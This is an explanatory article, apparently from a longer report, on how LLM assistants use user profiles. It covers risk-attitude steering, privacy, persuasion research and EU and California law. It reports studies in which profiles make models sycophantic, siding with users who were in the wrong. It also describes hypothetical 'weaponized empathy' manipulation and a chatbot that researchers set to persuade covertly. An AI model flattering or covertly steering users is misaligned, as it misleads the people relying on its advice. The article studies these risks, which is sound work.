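Developers can shift a model's risk attitude, but fitting it to a particular user is harder. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave small open models a 13-question risk questionnaire. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 ("average") with neutral instructions, 44.6 ("high") with bold ones and 15.9 ("low") with cautious ones. Such instructions set the direction of the change but give little control over its size. Adding example choices to the prompt gave unstable results, while further training on choices that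 fitted a target attitude worked best.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, adjusted the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 9B as it answered. This changed both its choices between gambles and its ratings of how risky real-world events were. The second effect would be a serious flaw in an adviser, because a client who is willing to take a large risk still needs an accurate estimate of it.

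### Profiles can make assistants too agreeable

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. To test whether giving a model information about a user increases it, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person asking had done anything wrong.

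| Model | Sycophantic answers with no user information | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile made from the chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

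The conflicts were not the students' own, so the profiles gave the models no good reason to side with them. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference. Memory profiles had a larger effect than raw chats, possibly in part because only the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Testing the instruction and the profile separately would show how much each contributed.

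*Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found more sycophancy with memory systems than with the original chat history, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts memories. This is plausibly because extraction removes doubts and circumstances. For example, "I think I was right to leave my job, but my partner disagrees" might become "User is confident about leaving their job".

The result was different when Jain and colleagues asked the students how closely two models' explanations of policy issues matched their own views. Adding the students' chats made no significant difference on average. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it could not infer them at all. Better inference can therefore make a model mirror a user's views more closely.

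Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on a wider range of subjects, using 3,298 messages written for invented users. They counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. Adding the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points.

A conversation with a different invented user also raised sycophancy, while long impersonal text lowered it slightly. (In the study by Jain and colleagues, unrelated conversations raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three models.) About 7 points is probably a better estimate of the average effect across subjects, but the increase can reach 45 points when someone asks whether they behaved badly.

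### Fewer options and irrelevant traits

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked for three side effects in 13 models. They compared answers given without user information, with a profile, and with retrieved past conversations. The table averages their results across the models, and lower scores mean stronger side effects.

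| Measure, from 0 to 100 | No user information | Profile | Retrieved conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100 | 51 | 95 |
| Including the options that would be useful to the user | 81 | 43 | 55 |
| Resisting the user's preferences when neutrality is better | 87 | 31 | 67 |

Models differed most on irrelevant details. With a profile, GPT-5.4 Mini still scored 97, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11. Profiles also reduced accuracy on maths, common-sense and general-knowledge questions by up to 4.3%, although the answers did not depend on who the user was. Retrieved conversations alone had no significant effect on irrelevant details, probably in part because the software first checked whether a question needed them. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that other memory systems retrieved many entries even for completely unrelated questions, and that models then gave those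 entries too much weight.

The scores probably overstate the harm. Each profile covered ten characteristics, including health and emotions, which left a lot of information that could be misused. The researchers also measured bias partly by how far an answer moved from a general one, so answers written without user information tend to score better. Leaving out some useful options can be sensible, since a user may prefer five good suggestions to twenty. It is more worrying that the omissions varied with characteristics such as gender, age and physical health, and the researchers conclude that these omissions amplified stereotypes.

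Other studies found smaller or mixed effects on variety. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), AI agents used people's profiles to choose between Facebook pages those people had liked. The agents' choices covered a narrower range of topics than the people's own (by 0.31 standard deviations), and the followers of the chosen pages were slightly less psychologically varied (by 0.09). In *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026), profiles written by a language model produced lists that were about 4% more varied but 18% to 20% less novel than those from a simpler method.

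A wrong preference can do more damage than an irrelevant detail. When Wang, Wu and colleagues reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. An assistant that had the job-leaver's preference backwards might therefore argue just as confidently for the wrong choice.

Asking a model to consider first whether it needs the user's information solves only part of the problem, because a model can easily stop mentioning a trait while still letting it shape the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this step raised the score for avoiding irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91.0. The score for including useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9, whereas it was 83.0 when the model had no user information.

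Developers can also change how they organise memories. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, grouped them by area of life, such as work or health. Across seven models, their best format reduced the influence of memories from one area on answers about another by an average of 8.8%, without making the answers less useful. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, instead added a step in which the model reasons about what the user meant. This fixed 80% of the bad cases they had found in a commercial assistant, but the 80% figure doesn't measure how often the step might make a good answer worse.

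### When to tailor, use a standard answer or ask

An assistant can decide how to use a profile by comparing the costs of its options. Suppose that a standard answer costs 1 because it suits nobody perfectly. A tailored answer costs 0 if the profile is right and 4 if it is wrong. (A wrong profile can be worse than none, as the stock-ranking experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues suggested.) Asking the user costs 0.2 for the interruption and, for now, always produces the right answer. If *p* is the chance that the profile is right, then:

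Expected cost of tailoring = 4 × (1 − *p*)

| Chance that the profile is right | Expected cost of tailoring | Best choice if the assistant can't ask | Best choice if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | Standard answer | Ask |
| 65% | 1.4 | Standard answer | Ask |
| 75% | 1.0 | Tailored and standard answers tie | Ask |
| 84% | 0.64 | Tailored answer | Ask |
| 97% | 0.12 | Tailored answer | Tailored answer |

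Tailoring an answer to the profile is better than giving the standard answer only when the profile is right more than 75% of the time, and better than asking the user only when it is right more than 95% of the time. To be right 75% of the time for a typical user, a model's estimate would need a correlation of about 0.71 with the user's true score, according to the median formula for personality scores. Even the chatbot that deliberately sought information about traits was right only about 65% of the time, so acting on its guess would be worse than ignoring it.

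Asking is less useful when users don't know the answer, which may be true of novice investors. If their replies are right only 80% of the time, the expected loss from asking and then tailoring is 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.0, the same as from giving the standard answer. Five interruptions also add up to the same loss as one standard answer.

Weak inferences are more useful when mistakes do little harm. Suppose an assistant is choosing between a formal and a casual tone. A standard tone carries a loss of 0.1, the wrong tailored tone 0.15, and asking still carries a loss of 0.2, so asking is worse than getting the tone wrong. If the inference is right 65% of the time, tailoring has an expected loss of 0.15 × 0.35, or about 0.05, which makes it the best choice.

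But changing tone can sometimes do harm. Wang, Wu and colleagues note that adapting to a user's mood may help in companionship or mental health settings but be irrelevant to a factual question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic. An assistant can safely adjust its tone only if its facts and criticisms stay the same.

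Changing the order of options is also fairly safe if the user can easily see all of them, because a wrong guess adds only a few seconds of reading. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026) warns that order may matter much more when an assistant shows only one or two options, because an option ranked third may not appear at all.

For the user who left a job, the assistant could describe stock funds first, still include cash and bonds, and ask a question before suggesting how much to put in each. The remark about the job can help it choose that question, for example whether the user now has a steady income.

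## Privacy, persuasion and the user's control over the profile

When an assistant asks whether a user has a steady income, the user can decline to answer. Users don't have that choice with passive inference, because the assistant uses things they said for other reasons.

### Why silence does not protect a trait

Users can keep a fact private by not mentioning it. The user who left a safe job, for example, can ask about investing without giving their salary. An attitude to risk is harder to keep private, because the user would have to know which remarks reveal it. They might guess that the story about leaving the job does, but they probably wouldn't suspect their questions about travel insurance.

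Cögendez and colleagues inferred personality traits from real ChatGPT histories, and they treat this as a privacy risk because others could use the traits to influence people. Users could avoid discussing subjects such as relationships, but they would then lose the help they wanted with them.

If a user deletes a trait from their profile, a model may infer it again from whatever is left. Schneier on Security published a prompt that made ChatGPT show its summary of a user. One reader tried it, then asked what the summary implied about their personality, and ChatGPT scored them on five traits. The reader agreed that they had a libertarian streak but not that they had a long attention span.

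Users also reveal information about other people who never agreed to share it. In the month-long chatbot study, one participant discussed her mother's politics and another described his roommate's habits. Yun and colleagues point out that a system could build value profiles of these people without their knowledge.

In that study, 14 of the 20 participants said they did not feel uneasy seeing AI analyse their conversations, but 17 were worried about companies using the technology to create value profiles. The sample was small and young, so the proportions may differ among other users, but the responses suggest that people who accept one use of their chats do not necessarily accept others.

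Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which an assistant uses its apparent understanding of people to deceive or steer them. For example, an assistant that earns commission on a fund might tell the job-leaver, "You've always done things your own way, and this fund suits people like that." The first half could be true even if the fund is a bad investment. They propose separating support from suggestions and letting users see what the assistant is trying to achieve. Their chatbot had no hidden aim, so the study did not test whether such manipulation works.

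### When an explanation changes the user's mind

The man who rated himself 5 on national security got a 2 from Gemini because he had not talked about it. He did not dispute the lower score. When he read Gemini's explanation, written in his voice, that he didn't really think about the subject, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

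He may have been right to change his mind, since people do overstate their concern for things that sound admirable. But his agreement is weak evidence of that, because the explanation may have persuaded him. People can also care about security without thinking about it, particularly if their country has always been safe.

People readily accept vague descriptions of themselves even without an explanation, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect. In a classroom experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them what looked like an individual result. All the results were identical, and Forer had taken most of the statements from an astrology book. The students rated the description's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average.

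People can also accept a value profile as accurate because it fits nearly everyone, as "You want independence, but security matters to you too" does. Yun and colleagues asked participants whether a graph of topics from their chats accurately represented their values, and the average rating was 3.95 out of 5. Gemini also inferred participants' questionnaire answers from the same chats, but these matched their actual answers only modestly.

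A better test would show users their own profile among three profiles of other people, all similar in length and tone, and ask them to pick theirs. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. An assistant can also ask for the user's view before showing its inference. Yun and colleagues suggest this as a way to make people think before they defer to the assistant. It takes longer, but the explanation doesn't influence the user's answer.

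### How persuasive AI is without a profile

AI can be very persuasive without knowing much about the person it is talking to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters on British policy issues. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance, but the AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

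The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply quickly. When it had to write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

Hidden persuasion looks much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment that recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against their view of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for people who had one openly persuasive conversation. The researchers chose a subject that few people feel strongly about, expecting this to make persuasion easier. A shift of 0.034 is tiny for one person, but it could matter in a close vote if a widely used assistant produced it.

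### What a profile adds

To find out what a profile adds, researchers have to compare the same AI with and without it. Comparing a personalised AI with a human mixes the effect of the profile with the AI's general skill.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. They gave some opponents the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. It was not significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without them (*P* = 0.07). The paper originally reported a significant advantage because of a calculation error, which they corrected in *Author Correction* (2026).

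Other researchers tested tailoring in different ways:

- Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people in total. The personalised models used people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and some also used demographic and political facts.
- Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared generic messages with ones that GPT-4 had tailored to people's survey answers. The subjects were immigration and schools.
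- *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared generic, correctly tailored and wrongly tailored appeals for donations.
- Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had an assistant argue against experts' advice about a fictional flood barrier. In some versions, it explained its arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

| Study | Effect of adding correct personal information |
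|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | More persuasive than plain GPT-4 about 60% of the time, leaving out ties (plausible range 49% to 69%) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 0.43 points more opinion change on a 100-point scale |
| Argyle and colleagues | No clear difference |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | Higher donations in one study, no clear gain in the other |
| Yazan and colleagues | Less persuasive when the assistant's tone was neutral |

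The estimate from Hackenburg and colleagues is the most precise, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64 points. By comparison, telling a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the effect of a basic instruction to persuade. This estimate is compatible with the results of Argyle and colleagues, whose experiments could reliably detect only differences of two points or more. The debate study is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or no benefit.

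In the flood-barrier experiment, the neutral assistant that didn't refer to people's backgrounds was the most persuasive. Analogies and a warm tone each made it less persuasive, but combining them brought its persuasiveness back up. Most participants who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they got. The analogies may have distracted people, so the experiment is weak evidence about tailoring arguments to someone's values.

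Yazan and colleagues describe research by Lin and others in which personalisation seemed to be the most effective persuasive strategy across three experiments. A fourth experiment added a group that received no personalised answers, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

The clearest gains come from studies of psychological traits, but those studies didn't measure the advantage of a tailored message over a generic one. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), 471 people judged pairs of AI-written iPhone ads, with one ad tailored to each end of a trait. The more extroverted people were, the more they preferred the ad for extroverts (a standardised effect of 0.29, where 0 is no effect). Openness and conscientiousness had smaller effects, and agreeableness had none. Because both ads in each pair were tailored,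 the comparison can't show that a matching ad beats a good generic one.

People's judgements of a message may differ from its effect on them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes, partly because earlier experiments changed people's trust in a chatbot without consistently changing their donations. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites research in which political ads matched to personality were only slightly more persuasive than untailored ones.

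Advertising studies can also compare AI with human writers without testing the effect of tailoring. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), people chose AI-written ads for their personality type over human-written ones 51.1% of the time. Both kinds were tailored, so the near tie doesn't show whether tailoring made the ads more appealing.

Few of these experiments tailored messages to values, and none of the five in the table used a value profile inferred from ordinary chats. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study of AI persuasion that explicitly used personalisation. Tailoring to values might work better than tailoring to demographic facts, because people usually care about their values but may not care much about their age or job title. But an inferred profile would contain more mistakes, and in *Prosocial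 Persuasion at Scale?* wrongly tailored appeals consistently did worse than generic ones.

Suppose a correct profile adds 0.43 points of opinion change and a wrong one subtracts the same amount. If the profile is right 65% of the time, the average gain is (0.65 − 0.35) × 0.43, or about 0.13 points. At 54%, roughly the accuracy of personality inference from short chats with an ordinary assistant, the gain falls to about 0.03 points.

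A company could also misuse a profile to choose whom to approach instead of what to say. For example, it could offer a risky fund only to users whose profiles include "comfortable with risk", and sell more of it without changing anyone's mind. These experiments could not detect this because they assigned people to messages at random.

A profile might also affect how people use the assistant. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people talk to an assistant about relationships on five consecutive days. Perceptions of the assistant changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it was personalised. But personalisation affected participants' attitudes and behaviour around sharing information and seeking advice. This matters for privacy because what people share becomes evidence for later versions of their profile.

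### How the law treats inferred traits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers inferred traits as well as facts people supply. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their preferences, interests, behaviour or economic situation. An assistant's scoring of a user's values or risk attitude fits that definition. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data.

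| GDPR right | What it gives the user | Limit for an inferred trait |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of the data, with its purpose and, where possible, how long the company will keep it | A score may mean little without the messages behind it |
| Correction (Article 16) | Correction of inaccurate data | Hard to prove that a score for "security" is wrong |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data | The model may infer the trait again |
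| Portability (Article 20) | A copy of data the user provided, to take to another service | Regulators' guidance excludes inferred data |
| Objection (Article 21) | An absolute right to stop profiling for direct marketing | Weaker for other purposes |

*Nowak* also shows why correction is difficult. The court said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so a candidate cannot use the right to correction to change wrong exam answers. By the same reasoning, the profile entry "seems comfortable with risk" might accurately record a model's guess but misdescribe the user's attitude. Labelling the entry as a guess would make it more accurate, but would not make it a sound basis for advice.

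Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a loan because of an inferred trait would probably count, but advice that a user can ignore often would not, even if following it costs them money.

The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal sensitive facts such as a person's political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation. Companies generally may not process such data without explicit consent or another specific exception. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection covers information from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact, in a case about publishing the name of an official's partner, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

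Risk attitudes and most basic values are not on the list of sensitive data, but a high score for tradition could be a clue to someone's religion, and a combination of values could be a clue to their politics. A company therefore cannot assume that a profile is harmless just because it has no headings for religion or politics.

California's privacy law also counts inferences about a consumer's characteristics, attitudes and psychological trends as personal information when a company uses them to create a profile. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that companies must disclose such inferences on request, including those they generated themselves. Consumers can ask companies to correct inaccurate information, but they face the same difficulty in proving that an inferred value is wrong.

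Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It usually does not cover ordinary tailored advertising.

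The same article prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. This might protect a user in severe financial difficulty after leaving a job, but it would not protect one who is simply anxious or loves novelty, because the list doesn't include personality traits or values. The Act also bans some systems that infer political or religious beliefs from biometric data such as faces, but that ban doesn't cover inferences from chats.

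The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in November 2025, so developers should check the current texts.

### Remedies and what they cost

An assistant can display each inference next to the remarks that led to it. If "comfortable with financial risk" appears beside "I left a safe job last year", the user can see that the evidence concerns work, not money. Without the remark, the inference would look plausible. Koo and colleagues built this into Value Faces, where users could click on a point in a chart to read the conversation, the rating and how informative the model had judged the conversation to be.

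Showing users the evidence for an inference requires the company to keep their messages, or at least excerpts. Koo and colleagues protected privacy by discarding the message text after scoring and keeping only numerical summaries in their research data. An assistant that did the same could not show users the evidence later. Explanations can also persuade people to accept mistakes, as they did with the national-security score. Yun and colleagues therefore suggest giving reasons against an inference as well as for it, and showing how uncertain it is.

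Letting users edit their profile entries is easy to build and works well for facts. It works less well for values, since people may change an entry to match how they would like to be. An assistant can keep both versions, such as "the user says security matters a lot" and "the user's past choices suggest otherwise", and ask the user which should guide a particular answer. It should not restore its own version after the next chat without telling the user.

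Many people will never look for such controls. In a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, 74% of American Facebook users did not know that the site kept a list of their interests and traits until the researchers directed them to it. Users also rarely ask ChatGPT to create the memories it stores, which suggests that most profiles grow with little attention from users. The participants who examined Gemini's reasoning closely did so in a paid interview, guided by a researcher. A profile page is therefore a poor safeguard unless the assistant also brings important entries to the user's attention, for example by asking about risk before it gives investment advice.

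Old profile entries can mislead, but deleting them also removes good evidence. Keeping only the latest ten of 30 remarks that are each weak evidence, and about separate events, could cut their combined reliability from 0.77 to 0.53 by the Spearman-Brown formula. An entry's expiry date should therefore depend on what it records. "Has no steady salary" may be out of date within weeks, while basic values usually change over years.

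Companies can limit the purposes a value profile serves, for example by promising to use it for advice but not for advertising, and an assistant can keep work chats out of answers about health. Users cannot easily check the first limit, so it needs outside audits. The second makes the assistant less useful, because some facts matter in several areas. An assistant that never uses family information in financial advice may fail to account for the children a user supports. Grouping memories by area of life had only a small effect in the tests by Hannoon and colleagues, which suggests that it is only a partial barrier.

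**Storage on the user's device.** Keeping the profile on a phone or laptop makes it harder for a company to combine millions of profiles or sell them. But if the assistant's model runs on the company's servers, the device still has to send the relevant entries with each request. Running the model on the device as well avoids this, but the model usually has to be smaller and less capable. Koo and colleagues also split the work between the user's device and a server. Their software read exported chat files in the user's browser, replaced names with generic labels, and sent the text to a model on servers the university managed. Although the labels hide who is speaking, the text can still identify people.

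The surest way to protect a trait such as religion or political opinion is for the assistant not to infer it. This makes the assistant less personalised, and a user who wants advice that fits their faith would have to mention it. The restriction is also hard to enforce, because a model can pick up a user's politics from the current chat and adjust its answer even when the stored profile leaves politics out. Developers can test for this by giving the model two versions of a conversation that differ only in a political cue, then comparing its answers to the same unrelated question.
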